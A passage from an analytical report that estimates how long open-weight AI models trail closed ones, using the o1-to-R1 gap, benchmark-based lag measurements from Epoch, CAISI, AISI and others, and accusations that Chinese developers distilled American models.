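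DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, in a paper on DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics. The algorithm raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. So DeepSeek already had people working on reinforcement learning for mathematics and most of the tools it would use for R1, but it did not yet have R1's result. DeepSeekMath was a small model, a neural network scored its answers, and its five-point gain was little indication of what the same algorithm would do for V3-Base.

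The ideas were also circulating more widely. Researchers had been training models on their own successful chains of thought since at least 2022. When the Q\* story broke, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type*, said that DeepMind was working on something similar and that academics had been exploring the ideas for a while. In August 2024, Google DeepMind and Berkeley researchers published a paper on improving a model's answers by using more computing power when it responds.

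*DeepSeek-R1* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model from August 2024. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary version. The stated purpose was to use a base model that could not have been trained on any reasoning model's output. The result shows that the method works without such text, which is relevant because V3-Base's training data included some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. It does not establish that DeepSeek discovered the method independently. The paper's wording can be read to mean that the experiment took place before o1's launch, but only the base model had to predate o1, and DeepSeek could have run the experiment much later.

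Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1 and reported a score of 77.5% on the 2024 AIME. Like R1, it used reinforcement learning without tree search or a judge for each step. Both companies had seen OpenAI's announcement four months earlier, so Kimi k1.5 is a second replication of o1 rather than an independent discovery. Still, the fact that two companies reached such similar methods at the same time suggests that these methods aren't very hard to find once people are looking for them.

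The timing suggests that the announcement mattered a great deal. No rival released a comparable model in the ten months between the first report of Q\* and o1-preview, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Moonshot all released reasoning models in the four months after o1-preview. This would fit the gossip Shlegeris passed on that rivals had not known the idea.

Better base models may explain part of the cluster. V3 came out only in December 2024, and DeepSeek found that its method depended heavily on the quality of the base model. Some rivals may also have had reasoning models before September and waited to release them until OpenAI had shown its own. If so, the announcement affected when they released their models more than when they built them, though the result for the public would have been the same.

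### What it is worth to know that something works

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that the most important fact the United States could reveal about atomic weapons was that they existed. He thought a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is about halfway to finding it. The "halfway" is rhetorical, but DeepSeek's early failures show why this knowledge helps so much.

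DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. The method worked only when DeepSeek moved to models with at least 32 billion parameters. After two such failures, a team has to decide whether its models are too small or its idea is wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team gives the idea a 20% chance of being sound, and that even a sound idea has only a 50% chance of working on any one small model. After two failures, the chance that the idea is sound falls to

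(0.2 × 0.5²) / (0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8) ≈ 6%

Most managers would stop there. A team that begins 99% sure, because it has watched OpenAI's model solve the problems, is still about 96% sure after the same two failures, so it will conclude that it needs a larger model and keep going. DeepSeek does not say when its failed attempts took place, so it may have persisted before it heard of o1. But a rival facing the same decision about a hidden advance would not have seen another model succeed.

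Rivals also learned from OpenAI's announcement which idea to try and how much they could gain from it. A company with a dozen promising research directions can pursue only a few at full scale. After 12 September 2024, such a company had good reason to put reinforcement learning first, and it could use a published score to judge whether its own version was good enough.

It is hard to say how long R1 would have taken without any of this. DeepSeek had the algorithm, the interest in mathematics and soon the base model, so it might have needed only a few extra months. Or it might have kept the work small, as it had with DeepSeekMath, and used its computing power elsewhere. The 4.3-month gap doesn't show which would have happened, because OpenAI had removed most of the uncertainty on the first day.

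The Q\* leak is the closest thing to a test of what happens when outsiders hear of an advance but cannot see it. Newspapers around the world reported the story in November 2023, and people who followed AI guessed at the method within days. But rivals released nothing comparable until after OpenAI had made a working model available.

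## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview, but that is the gap between just one pair of models. Estimates of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in 2026 range from about two months to about ten. The best open-weight models were usually two to four months behind on broad indexes that rely heavily on public tests, but more often seven to ten months behind on tests whose questions developers could not study beforehand.

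### Starting and stopping the clock

The lag is the time between the release of the first closed model to reach a given test score and the release of the first open-weight model to reach it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. The first closed model at that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier, on 1 September.

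Raschka counted again on 3 December and got 93 days. The two models compared were the same, but the lag had grown by 29 days because no open-weight model had scored higher in that time. On 1 December, Amazon had published the weights of its Ergo model, 175 days after the first closed model to reach the same score. Ergo's score of 323 made it the best American open-weight model but was too low to change the overall lag.

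The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. The average lag therefore depends on which days it includes. Suppose each new open-weight leader is 64 days behind on release and remains the best open-weight model for 60 days. Its lag rises from 64 days to 124 before the next one replaces it. The average is then 94 days, or about three months, over all days, but only about two months if it includes just release days.

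These are backward-looking lags, which measure the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models can match. A forward-looking lag would measure how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. Once a gap has closed, the two lags are the same length and differ only in the date they apply to. For example, the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 is the forward-looking lag for September 2024 and the backward-looking lag for January 2025.

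Only the backward-looking lag is available for the present. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody could know when an open-weight model would match that score. Averaging the lags for advances that have already been matched doesn't solve this, because the average for recent closed models would leave out the slow cases and come out too low. If open-weight developers had matched one closed advance from October by December but not another, the average would include only the first advance's short lag.

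Someone worried about a hidden advance needs a forward-looking estimate of how long the public would wait for a comparable open-weight model if the leading developer released nothing. Using a backward-looking lag as that estimate assumes that open-weight developers will match the next advance about as quickly as they matched the last one.

### One model, from two months behind to eight

DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and several groups have estimated how far it trailed closed models. DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives one figure based on the tests DeepSeek chose to report and another based on CAISI's own tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?*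 (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives one of the two shortest figures. Like Raschka, it counts back to the first closed model with the same score, but it uses a different Artificial Analysis index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on short hacking tasks.

| Basis for the comparison | Closed models that V4 Pro matched | Lag |
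|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| Tests that DeepSeek reported, as CAISI reads them | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own judgement | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI's own set of tests | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

The model is the same in every row, so the whole spread comes from the choice of tests and the rules for reading them.

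CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school exams, where it lets examiners estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. Each model i has an ability θ_i and each task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and every 200 points of extra ability triple its odds of solving any given task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released the day before V4 Pro, scored 1,260. By this measure, Opus 4.6's odds of solving a given task were about three times those of V4 Pro, and GPT-5.5's were about 12 times those of V4 Pro.

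The individual results show where V4 Pro lost ground:

| Benchmark (scores in %) | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions, public) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics, public) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, shown to few outsiders) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges from a public platform) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

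V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 on the public science and mathematics questions but well behind on the two benchmarks that outsiders could hardly have seen. This could be because DeepSeek trained the model towards public tests, deliberately or by leaving test questions in its training text. But the public tests in the table are also the easy ones, and when every model scores above 90%, a large difference in ability produces only a few points of difference in score. The kind of work may also explain part of the gap, since V4 Pro did badly on the hacking challenges even though they come from a public platform (CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks).

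### Public and private tests

A larger comparison from 2026 covers 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For most of them, the researchers set a threshold at every five percentage points and recorded when the first closed model and the first open-weight model crossed each one. This gave them about 110 usable pairs. Open-weight models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

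The difference is too large to ignore and fits what CAISI found, but several problems with the data could make the lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is. Sending private questions to a Chinese developer's own service risks a leak, so a benchmark's owner often runs the open-weight model through another company that promises not to keep the data. These companies sometimes set up a model badly, and the resulting loss of performance can be hard to notice. The researchers also suspect that closed developers had an advantage on some of the private tests. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and anyone who tests a closed model on the ARC-AGI puzzles has to send the puzzles through the model developer's service.

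Luck also affects the measured gap. The first model to cross a threshold is often one that happened to score a little above its true level. Benchmark owners usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models have more chances to cross early by luck.

Missing test runs are harder to correct for. If a benchmark's owner never tested the first open-weight model that could have crossed a threshold, a later model is recorded as the first and the lag looks longer. Skipping a closed model can make the lag look shorter. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge, for each threshold, whether an untested model would probably have changed the result, and they dropped the doubtful cases. They overruled it several times, always to keep a case it had recommended dropping. This is a reasonable way to handle incomplete data, but the lags then depend partly on guesses about how untested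 models would have scored.

Bad hosting, at least, cannot explain the eight-month gap that CAISI found. CAISI ran V4 Pro on chips it rented, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond. It also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 Pro look worst.

The private tests are the better guide to whether an open-weight developer could have exposed a secret, even if they overstate the lag by a month or two. A developer can raise a model's score on a public test by training it on similar questions, so the model may match a closed rival on that test but not on unfamiliar work. The lag on ordinary work could plausibly be longer than on any benchmark, because closed developers have more paying customers and learn from what those customers do. None of these measurements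 test that possibility.

### What counts as catching up

Epoch AI's figures are the most widely quoted. In October 2025, it reported that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months and about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, it reported that the gap had averaged four months and eight points since January.

The two May figures don't seem to fit together. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points should take

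8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

and even at 15 points a year it would take 6.4 months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch's generous definition of catching up. An ECI score is an estimate, so Epoch recalculates the index many times, each time from a random redraw of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that is probably worse can still count as a match. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher, the lag rises to six months. The remaining few weeks are not surprising, since closed models improve in jumps and the eight-point gap is uncertain (Epoch's 90% interval runs from 7 to 11 points).

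Epoch also measures the lag from a later date than Raschka does. Raschka counts from the first day a closed model reached the score, while Epoch counts from the last day the leading closed model was not significantly better. Suppose one closed model comes out on 1 January, a much better one replaces it on 1 April, and an open-weight model matches the January model on 1 June. The lag is five months by Raschka's rule and two by Epoch's.

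Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag and CAISI's estimate of eight months are closer than they look. Epoch's figure is six months under the stricter definition, and Epoch says its estimate probably understates the gap because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

The choice of closed model can matter even more. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released on 23 July 2024, 71 days behind, whereas Epoch AI's older estimate was about 16 months. Raschka's lag starts with the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the first closed model to score as high as Llama, and Epoch's starts with the release of GPT-4. The first lag measures how recent a closed model Llama could match, and the second measures how long the public waited for an open-weight model as good as GPT-4. Llama also nearly matched the first GPT-4o in Epoch's October 2025 scores, with 128.1 points to 128.4, so the short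 lag is not peculiar to Raschka's index.

The 16 months between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are more relevant to a hidden advance because they are counted from the advance itself, the release of GPT-4. By the time Llama 3.1 came out, closed developers had released several models better than GPT-4, and Llama 3.1 passed most of them at once. Measuring the lag only at Llama 3.1's best score leaves out how long open models took to match the earlier closed models.

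The comparison of 17 benchmarks includes those lower levels, which partly explains why its lags are long. When an open-weight release crosses several thresholds at once, each crossing can count, including crossings of old thresholds that no earlier open-weight model had reached. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 added a gap of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2 this way, although its best score there trailed closed models by less.

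The measured lag can also depend on whether it ends when the open-weight model launches as a service or when its weights are published. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Raschka's 95-day lag for Kimi K3 runs from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April to 27 July. Counting to 16 July would make it 84 days.

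An eleven-day wait between a model's announcement and the publication of its weights hardly matters, but the wait can be much longer. For Llama 3.1 it was 96 days. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the analyst firm RedMonk found developers were generally taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons rather than safety reviews. If this trend continues, lags measured to the date weights are published will grow even if open-weight developers are catching up just as fast. The public would often learn what a model can do from the announcement or the hosted service before anyone could download it.

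### Hacking, furniture and long tasks

A single index can hide large differences between skills, and governments have measured hacking more carefully than any other skill. In July 2026, AISI tested two open-weight models, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI separately concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

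AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with difficulty ranging from a technically minded beginner's level to that of someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. Only eight of the tasks were at the expert level, so the result is mainly evidence about easier work.

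In the other tests, a model had to break into simulated computer networks without help. The network AISI describes in most detail has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

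AISI's overall figure of four to seven months combines the two kinds of test. AISI gives the networks less weight because it has only a few of them and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks a particular hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. But the longer lag on the networks still matters, because a real attack is more like a 32-step intrusion than a short puzzle. AISI also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

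Three months later, Epoch AI found in *Open-weight models* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, lagged closed models by six to seven months on an index made only from hacking tests. That doesn't necessarily contradict AISI. GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August, when SemiAnalysis discussed it, so a lag counted to mid-October would be eight weeks or more longer than one counted to its release.

The closed models had also improved sharply. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing, and AISI warned that its measured lag of four to seven months did not predict how soon open-weight models would match them. GLM-5.2 was being compared with closed models from before the jump. Because the lag measures how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now, it leaves out newer advances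 and can shrink while the difference in ability grows. In the first test of a newer open-weight model, UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the latest closed models, which suggests that the jump was hard to match quickly. On Raschka's general index, however, Kimi K3 had matched GPT-5.5 in 95 days.

Epoch AI found a similar lag on a subject that developers have much less reason to train for. It asked models about 60 photographs from three builds of IKEA furniture to test how well they reason about objects in space. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. That lag is much closer to CAISI's eight months than to the two or three on the general indexes, though the test is small.

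Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, measured the lag in another way, using METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The September 2026 edition of Mozilla's report, described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, fitted separate trends to closed and open-weight models. Closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and open-weight models reached the same length about 4.4 months later. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to Epoch's four months.

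Mozilla tested the models as companies host them, not as an ordinary owner would run them. The weights of Kimi K3 alone take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up needs at least 64 specialised chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top on Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. These lower scores matter a lot to someone who wants to run a model privately, but they matter less for exposing a hidden advance, because a few well-equipped testers can show the public what a model can do.

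### Whether the gap is closing

Estimates differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking, as well as on its size. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and had since grown on both public and private tests. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months, and newer ones trailed by 4 to 7 months. yaroslavvb also found a shrinking lag, from almost 10 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026.

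The starting point accounts for much of this, because a trend that starts from DeepSeek's V3 will point down and one that starts from its R1 will point up. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, less than four weeks apart, but V3 has the longest lag in one series and R1 the shortest in another. V3 was an ordinary language model that reached the level of Claude 3 Opus almost ten months after Opus came out. R1 added reasoning to V3 and matched a much newer closed model.

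SemiAnalysis argued in August 2026 against fitting a single trend line to all these years. Developers train for each benchmark until every good model does well on it, so a test that separated models clearly in 2023 is of little use for comparing those of 2026. The firm divided the history into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic (models that carry out long tasks on their own). At the start of each era, a closed developer finds something new and pulls ahead, and the others then work out what it did. SemiAnalysis ran each era's models on that era's own tests and found that open-weight developers took half as long in each era as in the one before to match the first closed model.

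That measure is forward-looking because it starts from the closed advance. It also avoids crediting Llama 3.1 for matching GPT-4o while ignoring the long wait for an open model to match GPT-4. But three eras give only two halvings, and someone had to choose where each era began and which model opened it. SemiAnalysis concludes that "Nothing stays secret forever", but every closed model in its comparison was already available to the public.

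The change in Epoch's figures for the lag, from three months to four, is too small to establish a trend. The three-month figure is an average from January 2023 to October 2025, while the four-month figure covers only the first five months of 2026.

Mozilla's calculations show that a fitted trend can mislead. In the September edition, the length of task that open-weight models could handle doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, a lag of 4.4 months would disappear in less than a year, and open-weight models would then lead. Mozilla gives a good reason not to expect this in its chart caption, quoted by Tom's Hardware: "the gap resets every release cycle."

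Its July edition had measured the gap in percentage points on leading benchmarks. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that closed models' lead fell from 8 points in January 2024 to half a point that August and almost nothing in February 2025, then rose to 3.3 points. The half-point figure dates from the month before OpenAI released o1-preview, so OpenAI already had its reasoning model, or was close to having it, when open-weight models appeared to have nearly caught up.

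### What release dates leave out

In each of these comparisons, a closed developer had already released a model as capable as the open-weight one, so the open-weight release revealed no hidden capability. The lag still gives a rough idea of how long a closed developer could have held its model back before an open-weight model matched it. If Anthropic had held back Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot had still published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the public would have seen a model as good 64 days after Anthropic's actual release date, or sooner if another closed developer had released one first. Measured by private tests, the wait would probably have been longer. The estimate also assumes that Moonshot would have done as well without learning from Anthropic's model, which is doubtful for any developer that relies on distillation.

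Any time Anthropic had the model before releasing it would add to those 64 days. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI gives this as another reason its estimate may be too short, since leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.1 for six months before releasing it, and Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro for one month before publishing the weights (both numbers are invented), Moonshot would have needed about seven months to catch up, but the published lag would still be 64 days.

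## Distillation and its dependence on access

American officials and AI companies accuse several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of training their models on the outputs of American closed models. If the accusations are true, open-weight developers kept their lag behind closed models short partly by training on the models they were trying to match. They could not do that with a model that outsiders had never been allowed to use, so a rival would probably take longer to match a hidden advance than the published lags suggest.

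### How one model learns from another

A developer who wants to distil a stronger model (the teacher) into a weaker one (the student) starts with a large set of questions. It sends them to the teacher, collects the responses and throws out the bad ones. A program can check answers in mathematics and code, while other subjects need a person or another model as judge. The developer then fine-tunes the student to reproduce the remaining responses one token at a time. If x is a question and y_1, y_2, … are the tokens of the teacher's response, training minimises

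loss = −Σ ln p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token. A token that the student gives a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss, while one it gives a 90% chance adds only 0.1. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google described a version of distillation in which the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. A company that sells access to a closed model usually returns only the text, so outsiders have to train the student on that.

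In distillation, the teacher's text is a much richer signal than the single score R1-Zero received for each whole answer, because it gives the student a target at every token. The student can learn even from problems it has never solved, where reinforcement learning would teach it nothing, because the teacher's developer has already done the trial and error that found the solution.

### Answers, reasoning and grades

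A student model trained only on final answers can learn facts, style and the solutions to hard problems, but it has to learn how to reach those solutions without examples. A reasoning trace, the chain of thought before the answer, also contains the intermediate steps, false starts and checks. Traces are therefore the most valuable thing to copy from a reasoning model, which is one reason OpenAI hid o1's.

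A developer can also use the stronger model as a grader. The student writes its own answers, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is useful for work that no program can check. Because the student isn't imitating the teacher's answers, it may find solutions the teacher would not have written, but it may also learn to exploit the teacher's grading mistakes. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek used Claude models both to write step-by-step reasoning for training data and to grade answers against written criteria.

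### What distillation did for a small model

DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. It trained one version by reinforcement learning, as it had trained R1-Zero. It fine-tuned the other on about 800,000 examples, the same set it had prepared with its own models for R1, and used no reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, with R1's own for comparison:

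| Test (scores in %) | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |
| Average | 58.5 | 71.6 | 78.6 |

The distilled version closed about two-thirds of the gap between the version trained by reinforcement learning and R1, a model 21 times their size. The version trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size, so it was not a weak baseline.

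Distillation's advantage is sometimes smaller. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a similar test by the French company Mistral, in which a 24-billion-parameter model averaged 60.7 after distillation and 58.9 after reinforcement learning alone. The advantage presumably depends on how good the teacher is and how well the developer runs the reinforcement learning, but two experiments are too few to separate these effects.

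DeepSeek also had advantages that a competitor would lack, since it owned the teacher, could read every trace and could ask as many questions as it liked. Its student still remained behind R1 on all four tests. Distillation is a cheap way to follow a stronger model, but it helps a developer much less in surpassing one. DeepSeek concluded that further advances might still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

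### Accusations and replies

In January 2025, days after R1 came out, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but it did not publish that evidence. DeepSeek responded that September in documents released with its *Nature* article. According to Scientific American, the company said that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained the base model, V3-Base, on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not intentionally add synthetic data from OpenAI, although some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

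That leaves open how much V3-Base learned from those pages. But OpenAI did not show users o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek would have had trouble getting the most useful material for training a reasoning model even if it had tried.

Anthropic's accusations are more detailed. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added much larger counts and more companies. All the figures below are Anthropic's own:

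| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | disclosed February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | disclosed February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | disclosed February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
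| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |

DeepSeek's distillation of R1 took only 800,000 examples, so all of these counts except DeepSeek's first and Xiaomi's are easily large enough to matter. However, an exchange isn't the same as a training example. Some exchanges were requests for Claude to grade or clean up data, and some were requests from the Chinese companies' own customers.

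Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customer requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period. If that is right, an outsider testing Kimi through Moonshot's service could have been measuring Claude without knowing it. Testers avoid this risk by running published weights on their own chips, as CAISI did with V4 Pro.

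Anthropic has an interest in these accusations because it competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. In February it argued that these companies' apparently rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Its attributions rest largely on account records that outsiders cannot inspect. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, and China's Commerce Ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of large-scale distillation.

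Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 while developing Kimi K3, citing information held by the US government. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, analysed K3's responses and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. A model can learn to do this from web pages containing Claude's answers, so the finding is only modest evidence of deliberate copying. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers saw no evidence for Kratsios's claim, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

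In September three US security agencies repeated the claim about Fable 5. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuses six companies of distillation and calls it the core of how they develop models. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but DeepSeek couldn't have used GPT-5 to build the original ones.

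Anthropic's own report gives the Fable claim little support. It says that Moonshot sent the vast majority of the forwarded requests to Opus, an older line of Claude models, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu. Moonshot also had at most six weeks to collect and use Fable's outputs, because Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. That is long enough for some late fine-tuning but hardly for the main training of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Moonshot probably trained on Claude's outputs in some form, but how much of K3's ability came from them is unknown.

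### Nobody can distil a model they cannot query

Whatever the truth about K3, all of these forms of distillation require the stronger model's responses. Outsiders without access to the model have no responses to copy and cannot use it as a grader. Even accidental distillation, of the kind DeepSeek described, requires people to have used the model and posted its answers online.

Anthropic's reports suggest that rivals copy the models they can access. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic then released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. All the campaigns in the September report targeted models on general sale, and Anthropic had seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. It might have missed some, but the same detection methods had found hundreds of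 thousands or millions of exchanges per company on other models.

A developer can also release a model while restricting access to some of its capabilities. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the model's safeguards interfered, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which it thought were less well protected. Such safeguards are incomplete. Anthropic's research found that a student model can gain dangerous skills from a teacher model's general reasoning, even when few of the training examples concern those skills. Rivals can distil skills this way only if the developer has released the teacher model.

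The consequence for the published lags is that adding the holding time does not fully correct them. Suppose a leader has a new capability on 1 January, and a rival working alone would match it on 1 November. The leader releases its model on 1 April. The rival learns from it, finishes early and releases a match on 1 July. (All the dates are invented, and the rival releases as soon as it is ready.) The published lag is three months, and adding the three-month holding time gives six. If the leader had released nothing, the public would have waited ten:

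wait for a hidden advance = holding time + release lag + time the rival saved by learning from the release

In the example, this is 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 months. The last term includes everything the rival gained from the release: knowing that the advance was possible, seeing what the model could do, and distilling it.

The correction matters most for Chinese open-weight developers, since Anthropic and the agencies have accused only Chinese companies. If OpenAI and Google rely little on distilling their competitors, the lags between the leading American companies need a smaller correction, although these companies also learn a lot from seeing each other's products.

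The Chinese companies could still use distillation if one leading company hid its best model. If Anthropic did so, for example, Moonshot could distil OpenAI's best public model and get close to it. But this would mostly help Moonshot approach the level of the best public model, and a hidden advance matters to the public only if it exceeds that level. If every leading company kept its best models internal, developers who depended on distillation would have to learn from public models that were falling further behind the hidden ones.

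### How many months distillation saves

The direction of this error is much clearer than its size. The three agencies say that distillation makes development timelines "significantly shorter", and Anthropic says that competitors can acquire capabilities in "a fraction of the time", but neither gives a figure in months. DeepSeek's experiment doesn't provide one either, because it compared the scores of two finished models and didn't measure how long a company would take to reach the same score without a teacher.

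R1 is some evidence that the effect can be small. If DeepSeek's denial is true, the company matched o1 on a hard mathematics exam in 4.3 months without training on o1's reasoning. Knowing that the method worked may have saved DeepSeek more time than copying would have.

Another test is whether the lag grows when a leader makes distillation harder. Anthropic strengthened its detection systems alongside Fable 5, and with Fable 5.1 in September 2026 it added a further protection for Claude's hidden reasoning. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro still reached Fable 5.1's level on Artificial Analysis's index after 64 days. Either distillation wasn't essential to Moonshot's progress, the company got past the protections, or it used other companies' models. The index also tends to overrate open-weight models. With only one release as evidence, the last term in the equation could be a few weeks or most of a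 year.

### Other ways out of the company

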